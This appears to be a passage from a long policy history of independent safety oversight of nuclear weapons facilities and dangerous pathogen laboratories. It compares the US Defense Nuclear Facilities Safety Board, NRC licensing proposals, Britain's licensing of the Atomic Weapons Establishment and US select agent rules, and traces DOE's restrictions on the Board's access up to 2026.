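Cost was the Board's best-known argument. In 1995 the NRC had estimated that regulating DOE would take 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year. That was roughly nine to twelve times the Board's annual cost of about $17 million. But the two figures covered different things, as two other estimates from DOE's 1996 planning help to show.

| Estimate | What it would pay for | Which facilities |
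|---|---|---|
| About $17 million a year | The Board's advice and monitoring | Defence nuclear facilities |
| $50 million to $60 million a year | The Board and the NRC sharing the work permanently | All DOE nuclear facilities |
| $150 million to $200 million a year | The NRC as sole nuclear safety regulator | All DOE nuclear facilities |
| $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion in total | DOE's own costs of moving to the NRC, over more than ten years | All DOE nuclear facilities |

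The NRC would have covered more facilities than the Board, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference in cost, since defence and clean-up programmes paid for 80 per cent of DOE's facilities. Most of the difference came from the number of staff. The Board had about 100 and cost about $170,000 for each, while the NRC's estimate works out at only about $125,000 to $136,000 for each new employee. The Board could stay small because it did not have to license thousands of facilities, write binding rules or bring enforcement cases.

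DOE did those jobs itself, and the Board's $17 million did not include what DOE spent on them. A fair comparison would set the cost of the Board and DOE's internal regulators against the cost of the NRC and whatever internal oversight DOE still needed. Dicus thought DOE could cut its own oversight enough to save money overall. Nobody had tested this at a defence site, and DOE might well have kept its old staff alongside the new regulator.

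DOE's estimate of its own costs was very uncertain. For the low figure, DOE assumed that one licence could cover many facilities and that productivity would rise by 40 per cent over ten years. For the high figure, it assumed a separate licence for each major facility or operation and no such rise in productivity.

Two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio provided better evidence. DOE owned both plants but had leased them to a separate corporation, and the NRC began certifying them in 1996. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) cited them to show how expensive outside regulation could be. At the Kentucky plant, staff spent 192,000 hours rewriting 1,500 procedures, and commercial nuclear managers replaced half of the senior managers. DOE put the total cost of bringing both plants up to the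 NRC's standards at $254 million.

However, DOE estimated that about $128 million of this was the cost of meeting its own standards. The NRC estimated that meeting existing DOE requirements would cost about $200 million, and that the requirements the NRC would add would cost about $40 million. So at least half the bill was for work that the plants should have done already. Much of the cost that an outside regulator exposed existed because DOE had not enforced its own rules.

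### The Board argues for its own survival

In 1997 Congress asked the Board what its role should be if DOE came under outside regulation, so the Board was in effect commenting on its own possible abolition. Conway compared the Board to the Marine Corps, an elite group that people periodically proposed to merge into something larger. The Board answered that no defence nuclear facility should move to an outside regulator. This went further than DiNunno's position in 1995, when he would have exempted only some of the facilities needed for the stockpile from outside regulation.

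The Board's main worry was that licensing would delay weapons work. Its 1998 report cited a proposed enrichment plant in Louisiana, whose licensing hearings had lasted years before the project failed. It also cited warnings from senior officials that even a modest delay in the weapons programme could damage national security. The officials had given these warnings while defending the programme against a lawsuit, so they had a strong reason to stress the harm from delay.

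The same report acknowledged that the hazardous waste law already let the President override regulators who were impeding a national security programme, and that courts could not review the decision. Congress could have included the same exception in a nuclear licensing law. It would not have prevented every delay, but it would have answered the objection that the NRC could overrule the President.

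The Board also denied that DOE still regulated itself. By the 1990s the EPA and the states did regulate DOE's hazardous waste, and the Department of Transportation regulated its shipments. But supporters of outside regulation were mainly concerned with the remaining nuclear hazards, for which DOE still set and enforced the rules.

The Board's most direct evidence that advice was enough was its own record. By late 1998 it had issued 38 sets of recommendations containing 174 items, and DOE had rejected none. But the Board had closed only 21 of the 38 sets. Supporters of outside regulation saw this slow completion as the reason a regulator was needed. Representative Daniel Schaefer of Colorado, for example, argued in 1998 that DOE would run many sites more safely if it knew a regulator with full enforcement powers was watching.

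Board members replied that DOE's real weakness was a shortage of technically competent staff, which new laws would not fix. They were probably right about the shortage. But the Board had been pressing DOE to hire better people since 1993, with limited success, so the shortage was also an example of advice failing to produce results.

The Board's arguments could be right even though it had an interest in surviving. Its members knew the weapons plants far better than the NRC did. The committee that wanted a regulator also had leanings, and DiNunno complained of a "strong bias" in favour of the NRC among its drafters. The Board's self-interest matters most for its claim to provide safety benefits comparable to a regulator's at much lower cost, because nobody independent had measured either set of benefits.

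### How the plan faded away

DOE never formally rejected outside regulation. In its 1994 strategic plan, it promised to seek outside regulation as soon as possible, but in its 1997 plan it promised only to evaluate the costs and benefits. DOE told GAO that this was a "more business-like" approach and not a change of position. An OSHA official concluded in January 1998 that DOE might no longer support the idea.

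GAO had long criticised DOE's self-regulation, but its poor opinion of the pilots further weakened support for the plan, according to Offenhauer. The NRC also became less enthusiastic after its chairman, Shirley Jackson, left in 1999. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which had rewritten Glenn's bill in 1987, continued to support the Board. The committee warned that outside regulation would raise costs and let "intervenors, lawyers, and the members of the judiciary" interfere with defence work.

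Representative Thomas Bliley of Virginia made one more attempt in March 2000, with a bill to put DOE's defence facilities under the NRC and abolish the Board from October 2001. By the end of 2000, supporters of outside regulation had given up. Congress had instead responded to DOE's management and security problems by creating the NNSA inside the department, which left the weapons work under the Secretary of Energy.

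The NRC did gain some authority over individual facilities. In March 1999 it licensed DOE to store damaged fuel from Three Mile Island in Idaho, and it called the licence the first of its kind issued to DOE. Congress also made the NRC responsible for licensing a planned plant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. So Congress was willing to have an outside regulator license work with weapons material, at least when the purpose was to dispose of it.

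In June 2002, DOE was still undecided about outside regulation. Its officials called the department's position "neutral" and wanted another study of the costs and benefits, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002), which covered DOE's science laboratories. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found that DOE still regulated more than 200 of its own high-hazard nuclear facilities through a system in which an internal office played a key part. GAO concluded that this system lacked independence. When the House Committee on Energy and Commerce released the findings, it reported that at least 31 of the facilities had operated for extended periods without meeting DOE's own nuclear safety requirements.

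## 1976 to 2026: Britain's licensed weapons factory and America's registered pathogen laboratories

Britain put its nuclear weapons factory under the civil nuclear regulator, a change that DOE studied and then dropped in the 1990s. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) develops and makes British warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. Because it belonged to the Crown (the British state in its legal form), it needed no nuclear licence. Timmins and Wilkie (1994), in *Nuclear weapons sites to be licensed for safety*, reported that AWE had been immune from prosecution and responsible for its own health and safety since its foundation.

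American laboratories that keep dangerous germs came under outside control by another route, through a law that applies to anyone who has them.

### Inspectors at Aldermaston

The government handed the running of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) to a private contractor, Hunting-BRAE, on 1 April 1993. While preparing for the handover, the Ministry of Defence had discussed possible licensing with the civil nuclear inspectors, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament. On 13 May the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated workplace safety and included the nuclear inspectorate, announced a full review. The review team combined nuclear inspectors with specialists in radiation, explosives, factories and occupational medicine, a minister said in Hansard (1993). The team visited all four main AWE sites and watched an emergency exercise, according to the catalogue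 entry for HSE's *The management of health and safety at Atomic Weapons Establishment premises*.

HSE published the results in October 1994. The Independent's *Safety 'lapses' at nuclear weapons plants attacked* listed some of them:

- The inspectors found 65 deficiencies that AWE had to correct within a year.
- AWE had no effective system for checking that equipment was safe before buying it.
- It had never held a full-scale emergency exercise until HSE insisted on one.
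- During an incident in December 1992, ministry police had stopped key staff from moving around the site.

HSE's director general, John Rimington, said that AWE would not have received a licence if it had been a civil nuclear power station.

The inspectors also found too few precautions against a runaway chain reaction in the area where AWE machined highly enriched uranium into weapon parts. They immediately stopped the work by serving a prohibition notice. Inspectors can serve such notices under general workplace safety law, and did so at Aldermaston years before AWE had a nuclear licence. DOE's advisory Board has never had the power to order work to stop.

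HSE's main recommendation was to end AWE's exemption from licensing. HSE had an interest in this, because its own inspectorate would do the licensing. But its findings were specific enough to check, and the government accepted them. Rimington credited the new contractor for its efforts, and the faults clearly predated its contract, so they reflect mainly on the decades when the establishment checked itself.

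### Three years to a licence

Rimington expected the government to hesitate over the cost of licensing. He said the Defence Secretary had to decide "how much is he prepared to pay to get that reassurance". On 18 October 1994, a day after the review came out, the defence minister Roger Freeman accepted licensing in principle. Nine days later he refused a public inquiry because, he said, it would divert effort from safety improvements (Hansard, 1994).

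The following March, the government, the inspectorate and Hunting-BRAE agreed that both Berkshire sites should be licensed during 1997, according to Hansard (1995). Timmins and Wilkie explained the delay by saying that a company must assess the safety of every activity on its site before it can get a licence. They described this assessment as the real purpose of licensing, because it makes managers take responsibility for safety, and inspectors can already enter a site that has no licence.

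The licence took effect on 1 July 1997. On the same day, the UK government's *The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 Amendment Order 1997* (1997) replaced the clause on the contractor's privileges and immunities under nuclear licensing law. The minister who announced the licence said in Hansard (1997) that the two sites would come "within the same regulatory regime as civil nuclear sites".

Hiring a contractor made licensing easier because it created a company that could hold the licence and answer for breaches. The company did not have to be privately owned, since AWE remained a licensed company after the Ministry of Defence took full ownership of it in July 2021. This weakens the American argument that a licence adds nothing when the government already owns the plant.

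Britain also licenses nuclear sites without requiring American-style public hearings, the feature of licensing that the Board feared most. Inspectors with security clearances can examine secret work and publish what is safe to release. The public learns less than it would from a hearing, but secrecy did not prevent licensing.

### What the licence requires

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over the inspectorate's work. A British nuclear site licence carries 36 standard conditions, and most tell the operator what to achieve without telling it how. The operator must make "adequate arrangements" and then follow them, and inspectors judge both, as ONR (2026) explains in a report on AWE. Several conditions matter particularly for weapons work:

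- Condition 11 requires emergency arrangements, which the operator must rehearse.
- Condition 22 controls experiments and changes to existing plant.
- Condition 26 requires suitable people to control and supervise operations.
- Condition 31 obliges the operator to shut down any operation that the regulator specifies.
- Condition 35 requires plans for taking old plants apart.

ONR can therefore stop dangerous work, and it can also withhold permission for a change. In 2016, a periodic safety review found shortfalls in a uranium facility at Aldermaston that supports the weapons programme. AWE rewrote the facility's safety case, the document that sets out the argument and evidence that a plant is safe, and then needed ONR's agreement to put it into use (ONR, 2021). DOE would not have needed the Board's consent for a similar change.

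ONR does not quite meet the strict test of external oversight, because it recovers its costs from the organisations it regulates, including AWE. But Parliament set the terms of the charges, so AWE cannot withhold the money or switch to a more lenient regulator, as a company could with a consultant.

### How ONR has used its powers

ONR mostly relies on inspections, warnings and deadlines. While a consortium that included Serco was running AWE, ONR served an improvement notice because AWE had failed to plan properly for its more radioactive waste. An improvement notice orders an organisation to correct a breach of the law by a set date. ONR saw no immediate "significant risk" to the public, according to Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Nuclear watchdog says Defence chiefs are breaking the law over radioactive waste*.

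ONR also places each site at one of three levels of attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. AWE was at the enhanced level in November 2021, when ONR's *Conventional Health and Safety Risk Prioritisation* (2021) examined how AWE ranked ordinary workplace risks. AWE announced in its annual report that Aldermaston had returned to routine attention in the year to March 2025.

In August 2024 workers at Aldermaston damaged an explosive component while assembling a unit for a test, because they had not followed the handling procedures. ONR (2024) said the accident could not have released radiation, but it served AWE with another improvement notice that October. It closed the notice after AWE strengthened its planning and supervision and inspectors watched the new procedures in use, according to the UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*.

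In January 2026, ONR inspected how AWE planned and supervised assembly work at Burghfield and gave it a green rating (ONR, *Atomic Weapons Establishment Burghfield*, 2026). In February, it inspected AWE's explosives unit as part of its work on safety leadership and culture (ONR, *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston*, 2026). In April, AWE tested its emergency arrangements across the Aldermaston site, as condition 11 legally required (ONR, *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston*, 2026). AWE had never held a full-scale emergency exercise before HSE's review.

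From October 2025 to March 2026, ONR listed no enforcement notices against AWE and issued one formal document under the licence, approving a change to AWE's decommissioning arrangements. ONR was also prosecuting the construction company Balfour Beatty over a worker's death at an AWE building site. The company pleaded not guilty in March 2026.

Licensing has not ended British weapons production. AWE still maintains the warheads for the submarine force and is planning new plants. ONR reported in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) that it was satisfied with AWE's strategy for getting future building projects permitted, and that a new enriched uranium plant would be the first test of that strategy. At the Devonport naval dockyard, which is also licensed, ONR allowed two nuclear submarines to dock earlier than the schedule required, according to its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual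 report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025).

These are the regulator's own accounts. The government is less content, arguing that British nuclear regulation, civil and military, has become too slow and cautious. Neither side has measured how much the licence has delayed the weapons programme or added to its cost, but nearly three decades of licensed work in Berkshire are strong evidence against the Board's 1998 warning that licensing might cripple such a programme.

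### What stayed with the ministry

The licence covers the sites and the work on them. The Ministry of Defence kept responsibility for the safety of weapon designs and submarine reactors, and oversees both through its own Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR). Congress had set similar limits on the Board's remit in 1988.

DNSR also regulates some places on land, including Vulcan, a former naval reactor testing site in the north of Scotland. It authorises the site through what it calls "a process akin to licensing" (DNSR, 2026) and reports every quarter to a local stakeholder group. The process may be as strict as ONR's, but the ministry is still regulating itself, because DNSR belongs to the department whose work it authorises.

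To close this gap, the UK government promises in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to merge DNSR into ONR by the end of 2028, with a "firewall" to protect national security. ONR would also have to consider national security, economic growth and the climate when it makes decisions. The independent regulator would therefore gain authority over more military work, but it would have to weigh the military's needs itself. The American NRC declined to regulate the weapons complex in 1987 partly to avoid such trade-offs.

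The reforms are running late. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations they are based on. In October 2026 the chief nuclear inspector judged the whole industry "safe and secure" but said that improvements in leadership had not yet taken hold everywhere. The sites that needed stronger action were Sellafield, Dounreay, Hartlepool and Sizewell B, all civil sites, according to *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026).

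### Genetic engineering: rules that came with the money

Britain could regulate its warhead factory by licensing one company. Dangerous biological work is harder to locate, because universities, hospitals, companies and government departments all do it, often in ordinary buildings.

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that the technique might create new diseases. In 1974 they asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to work out safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from ordinary good laboratory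 practice to sealed rooms. Each institution had to set up a committee to review its own projects.

The guidelines were conditions of funding, so the NIH could enforce them by cutting off grants. Under later versions, an institution that receives any NIH money for this kind of research must follow the guidelines in all such research, even projects paid for by private donations.

The NIH guidelines don't bind a company that takes no federal money. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover everyone, but none became law. The NIH invited companies to submit their projects voluntarily, and many firms said they followed the guidelines. They had reason to, because an accident could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. But nobody outside a firm could compel it to comply or reliably find out whether it had.

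Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had objected to a planned Harvard laboratory. In 1977, without waiting for Congress to act, the city council made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded it.

The early fears about recombinant DNA have mostly not come true, and the NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety built up. The gap in coverage therefore did little visible harm in this field. This is somewhat reassuring about the technique, but it gives no reason to think voluntary rules would be enough for work with pathogens already known to be deadly.

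### From shipping a pathogen to having one

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Having the bacteria was not in itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting himself to the supplier.

Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers. From 1997, a laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, before it shipped or received any of the dangerous germs and toxins listed as select agents. Like the usual rules triggered by a sale, this one did not cover material that stayed in place. A laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to register if it neither shipped any nor received more.

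In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people. Investigators had no complete list of American laboratories that held the bacterium. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biological defence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him.

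A law of June 2002 made possession enough to require registration. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent must register with the CDC or, for agents that threaten crops or livestock, the Department of Agriculture. The law covers companies, universities and federal agencies, regardless of who funds the work or whether anything leaves the building.

| Rule | What brings a laboratory under it | What escapes |
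|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Taking NIH money | Companies that take none |
| Transfer rules, 1997 | Shipping or receiving a listed agent | Laboratories that keep what they already have |
| Select agent rules, from 2003 | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent | Dangerous agents that are not on the list |

Registration is in substance licensing, because the government can refuse, suspend or withdraw it. A laboratory has to name a responsible official, write plans for security, safety and emergencies, and keep an inventory. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before they approve a registration, which lasts up to three years, and may return without warning. A few experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to a medicine that doctors use against it, need separate approval in advance. Possessing a listed germ without registration can bring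 up to five years in prison.

Rules that apply to possession are demanding because people can come to possess something without meaning to. The rules allow for this in hospitals, where a diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed germ in a patient's sample generally has seven days to destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. They were less help in July 2014, when government workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. Nobody had registered the vials because nobody knew they were there.

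Laboratories have been penalised for breaking the rules. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a livestock disease that can also infect people, and the university did not report it as the rules required. The CDC had not found the infection in its own inspections, and a campaign group uncovered it through a records request. After learning of the case, the CDC stopped all the university's work with select agents in June 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

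### Federal inspectors in federal laboratories

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the select agent programme, and both have laboratories that work with select agents. The programme therefore has a smaller version of the AEC's conflict of interest.

The danger became public in June 2014, when a CDC laboratory sent colleagues anthrax samples that it had not properly killed, and dozens of the agency's staff may have been exposed. A year later the Defense Department found that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for about a decade been sending live anthrax that it believed to be dead to nearly 200 laboratories. The rules do not cover dead spores, so Dugway's own mistaken judgement had exempted its shipments.

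The two agencies tried to reduce the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories, but in a 2017 report on high-containment laboratories, GAO found that the programme was still not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw. GAO's test closely resembled the five elements it had proposed for the weapons complex thirty years earlier. GAO pointed to an alternative in Britain, where laboratories that handle pathogens answer to HSE, the agency that had reviewed AWE.

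Swapping inspectors is better than having each agency inspect itself, but each knows that the other will soon inspect it. The programme is more independent of the military. In July 2019 the CDC, a civilian agency, halted select agent research at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory because the laboratory was not reliably decontaminating its waste water. The laboratory had to satisfy the CDC before it could resume, and some work restarted that November.

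### Risky experiments since 2011

The select agent list works best for known dangers. It is weaker against experiments that make a germ more dangerous, because the new germ may not exist until the experiment succeeds. In 2011, two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

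The government could add new products to the list, and in 2021 it added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. But to oversee the experiments themselves, it again relied on its control of funding. It paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and replaced the pause in 2017 with a special review of proposals to the health department. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy for federally funded research, due to take effect a year later.

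On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The term broadly means experiments that could make a germ more harmful or more contagious. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, and the suspension continued into 2026.

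The order also asked officials for a strategy to limit and track dangerous research that receives no federal money, the gap that the NIH guidelines had left in 1976. If they lacked the authority to do this, they were to propose legislation. They probably do lack it for germs that are not on the list, since a funding agency cannot impose rules on a laboratory it does not fund. Closing the gap would take a national law that covers experiments regardless of who pays for them, as the Cambridge ordinance has done in one city since 1977.

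## 2018 to 2026: How the board lost access, members and replies

While Britain was preparing to give its civil nuclear regulator more military work, the American Board was losing much of what Congress had given it in 1988. By the summer of 2026, the Board had one member instead of five, DOE was denying its staff access to documents and meetings that had long been open to them, and the Secretary of Energy had not answered the remaining member's complaints about this.

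### The first fight over access

In May 2018 DOE replaced its internal rules for dealing with the Board with Order 140.1. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reported that the order sharply limited the Board's access to contractors. DOE also claimed the right to decide what access the Board needed and to withhold documents written before a decision was final. The order defined the public as only people outside a site's boundary, which excluded the workers Conway had included from the start.

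The Board questioned DOE officials at a public hearing that August. Its staff testified that since May they had struggled to get information, including documents about safety problems at the Los Alamos plutonium facility (Insurance Journal, 2018). The officials denied that DOE was changing its approach to safety and refused to put the order on hold.

Congress sided with the Board in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. Under the act, the Secretary could no longer refuse access unless the person asking lacked a security clearance or did not need the access for their duties. The act also added workers to the Board's remit and forbade the Board to publish DOE's internal deliberations, a rule that makes sense only if the Board is entitled to see them. DOE issued a milder order, 140.1A, in June 2020, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on access to sites,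 staff and records. DOE refused no written requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28*.

So the system corrected itself, but it took almost four years and an act of Congress.

### A recommendation that DOE rejected

Secretaries of Energy accepted every recommendation the Board made in its first 20 years. DOE later rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned the tritium facilities at Savannah River. The Board feared that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose workers elsewhere on the site to large doses of tritium.

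In October 2023, after the rejection, the Board used its power to demand reports and required DOE to describe its progress on the facilities' safety every year. DOE delivered a report and a briefing in May 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) told Congress, in its account of that year's dealings with the Board, that it had added safety controls at the facilities for fires, heavy lifts and vehicle impacts. It is impossible to tell how many of these DOE would have added anyway, but the Board clearly still had some influence. The next report was due on 4 April 2026, and DOE missed the date without explanation.

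### How the Board ran out of members

The Board last had all five of its members in 2017, according to GAO's September 2025 review. It fell below its quorum of three for the first time in October 2023, under President Biden, and recovered in July 2024. It lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, finished his second term on 18 October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that his departure left only Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist whose term ends in October 2027.

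Under the 1988 law, Summers could have stayed until a successor arrived. The 2020 defence act that strengthened the Board's access also changed this rule, so that a member can generally stay past a term only to preserve a quorum of three. Reviews in 2018 had found that divisions among the members were damaging the agency, and Board officials told GAO that Congress wanted to make sure uncooperative members left. Those members all left, and a measure of staff satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. But the new rule also meant that Summers had to leave, because a board of two had no quorum to preserve, as ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explained. The exception therefore doesn't help a board that has already lost its quorum, even though such a board needs its remaining members more.

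Replacing members is slow even when a president tries. Both members serving in 2025 told GAO that their nomination and confirmation had taken more than a year. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee lost nearly two years of hers. Malone reported in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the White House said in the autumn of 2025 it was interviewing candidates. Lee was still signing the Board's letters alone in July 2026.

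### What one member can do

By the end of January 2026 the Board had gone a year without a quorum, and it lost the power to hold hearings and to make formal recommendations that the Secretary must answer. GAO had reported that the Board would then essentially be able to offer DOE only "non-binding advice". That phrase is a little misleading, because the Secretary could always reject the Board's advice.

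The Board issued its last recommendation in January 2024. It concerned the movement of radioactive material around Los Alamos, where the laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

The staff of about 110 kept working, and resident inspectors stayed at five sites. Before he left, Summers delegated some of his authority to senior officials, including the power to require reports from DOE. Lee later wrote that certain Board functions had also passed to the staff, as the law allows. Formally, the agency could still investigate, write letters and demand information.

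Officials at the Board worried that DOE would take such letters less seriously without a full panel of experts behind them. DOE's officials told GAO that the vacancies did not affect their day-to-day dealings with the Board. But by April 2026, when the Board had only one member, some of DOE's career staff were citing the lack of a quorum as their reason for not answering requests. Lee replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum. Nothing in the law obviously supports the staff's position.

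### From slow answers to refusals

DOE still supplied a great deal of information in 2025. It told Congress that in the fiscal year ending that September it had answered 181 requests with more than 3,000 documents, held 12 meetings or briefings with the Board, and completed responses to 13 of the Board's reporting requirements. Secretary Chris Wright took part in one of the meetings.

In her report to Congress on the second half of 2025, Lee (2026) recorded no formal refusals, but she described a delay that had the same effect. NNSA was designing an underground laboratory in Nevada for experiments on nuclear material, and its leaders were considering exempting it from requirements on fire suppression and evacuation. NNSA's own expert analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the matter. While they waited, NNSA's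 leaders conditionally approved the exemption.

The President's executive orders also caused some of the delay. DOE had accepted Recommendation 2020-1, which asked for clearer nuclear safety requirements, and had completed 11 of the 17 steps in its plan before October 2024. The most important remaining step was a new safety order, due in December 2024. DOE told Congress that it had paused all work on standards and directives to deal with the executive orders. The pause meant that the White House's deregulation programme took priority over a commitment DOE had made to its safety adviser.

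### The memorandum of 10 March 2026

On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's clean-up office, sent instructions to the managers of the field offices. They wrote that DOE must "fully cooperate" with whatever the law authorised the Board to do, and gave several reasons for policing the boundary:

- Field offices had complained that the Board's staff sometimes asked for things beyond the Board's legal remit.
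- The Board advises and does not regulate, so its staff have no business directing changes to work in progress.
- Its remit covers defence nuclear facilities, but DOE's sites also contain other buildings and activities.
- The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions.
- The President and the Secretary need to protect their private deliberations, and the Board may examine only standards "currently applicable", not drafts.

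Under the memorandum, a manager who doubted whether a request fell within the Board's authority had to withhold the information and send the request to headquarters and the department's lawyers. The memorandum took precedence over existing orders that conflicted with it, including Order 140.1A, which DOE was still citing to Congress in May as the rule governing its dealings with the Board.

Some of these reasons are good. An operator should know who is in charge when something goes wrong, and an inspector who gives instructions during a job can make that unclear. DOE is also right that the Board has no jurisdiction over an ordinary office block at Los Alamos. Officials may well write more candidly about a draft if they know no outsider will read it.

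In a letter to Wright on 29 April, the Board argued that DOE could not decide for itself that a request was out of bounds, because the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever "the Board considers necessary" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). It also objected that referring doubtful requests to more senior officials would make access neither prompt nor unfettered.

On weapons, the Board pointed out that McConnell and Sosson had left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its other work. The Board's engineers need to know something about a bomb to judge whether technicians are taking it apart safely.

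DOE's position looks weakest in the dispute over drafts, where the Board cited the 2020 amendment. DOE's argument about candour is a reasonable one to make to Congress, but DOE had in effect already made it with Order 140.1, and Congress rejected it. DOE then accepted that outcome in its revised order and in the 2022 memorandum of understanding.

DOE has a better case on requests that mix nuclear and other work, because the law lets the Secretary refuse a person who does not need the information for their duties. But the Board's lawyers read this as a limit on individuals, not as permission to overrule the Board about its own job, and their reading fits the rest of the law better. On 18 March, the Board's acting general counsel asked DOE's and NNSA's lawyers for a meeting. Six weeks later, they had neither scheduled one nor replied to the counsel's legal points.

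### Eight refusals

On 10 July 2026 the Board told Congress that its difficulties with access were the worst in its history. The Board's July report (2026) lists eight explicit refusals in six months, all by NNSA.

| What the Board's staff wanted | What NNSA said |
|---|---|
| To join NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call was only for NNSA and its contractors |
| Regular reports from the Nevada field office | Supplied with material on other facilities blacked out |
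| Nevada's schedule of work on safety documents | Supplied with material on other facilities blacked out |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge | They contained deliberative information |
| To observe planning sessions on ageing infrastructure | The sessions came before decisions and were largely about other facilities |
| Technical reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | They were for internal use |
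| To observe meetings on subcritical experiments | An "internal review" had decided against it |
| Schedules of subcritical experiments | They went beyond the Board's mission |

The most troubling refusal concerned the Pantex plant. NNSA, which is part of DOE, had permanently exempted a secure area there and a project to stage materials from DOE's basic rules for analysing nuclear hazards. The Board, the only independent overseer, asked to see the technical reviews on which the approving official had relied. NNSA refused on 2 June, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

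Subcritical experiments subject nuclear material to extreme conditions without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Board's staff had received the schedules consistently until February 2025 and used them to plan which hazardous work to review. Refusing to provide the schedules makes it much harder to examine an experiment's risks before it takes place, although it does not hide the experiment for ever.

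Losing the safety call was less severe because NNSA sent the Board the slides, but the staff missed what people said aloud, which may be the useful part of a call about recent safety problems. NNSA confirmed in January that it was refusing access to the call, and the Nevada office stopped sending its reports the next day, so the March memorandum reinforced a practice that some officials had already begun. On 16 April, Board staff and their inspector general met the Nevada field office's general counsel to discuss the office's "recent trend" of denials, according to the *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026).

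The Board also listed requests that DOE had neither granted nor refused. One was for a review of the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon. The Board's staff had asked for 33 documents and met with the plant and Sandia National Laboratories. On 11 March, NNSA paused its support for the review to consider whether the Board had jurisdiction. Four months later, NNSA had not announced an answer, and the Board could not do the review.

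Most of the eight refusals concern plans, drafts and schedules, which the board needs if it is to give advice before decisions are made, though eight is a small number compared with the thousands of documents DOE supplied the year before. Lee had asked Wright to grant the outstanding requests or refuse them himself by 30 May, since the law gives the Secretary the power to refuse, but Wright did not respond.

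### Less for the public to read

The Board's routine reports have long been the easiest way for outsiders to learn about conditions at the plants. In July 2026 the Board suspended publication of many of them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). The suspension was partial or temporary, because by October the press was quoting a September staff report on two near misses at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico (ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026)). Public findings were one of GAO's five elements, and for a time the Board published fewer of them.

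Meanwhile, DOE was changing the rules that the Board exists to review. On 13 August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories, production plants and sites, and cancelled four others. DOE said it aimed to judge contractors by their performance instead of their compliance with procedures. This approach has some merit, and British nuclear licences take a similar one, but in Britain an independent inspector judges the result and can stop the work.

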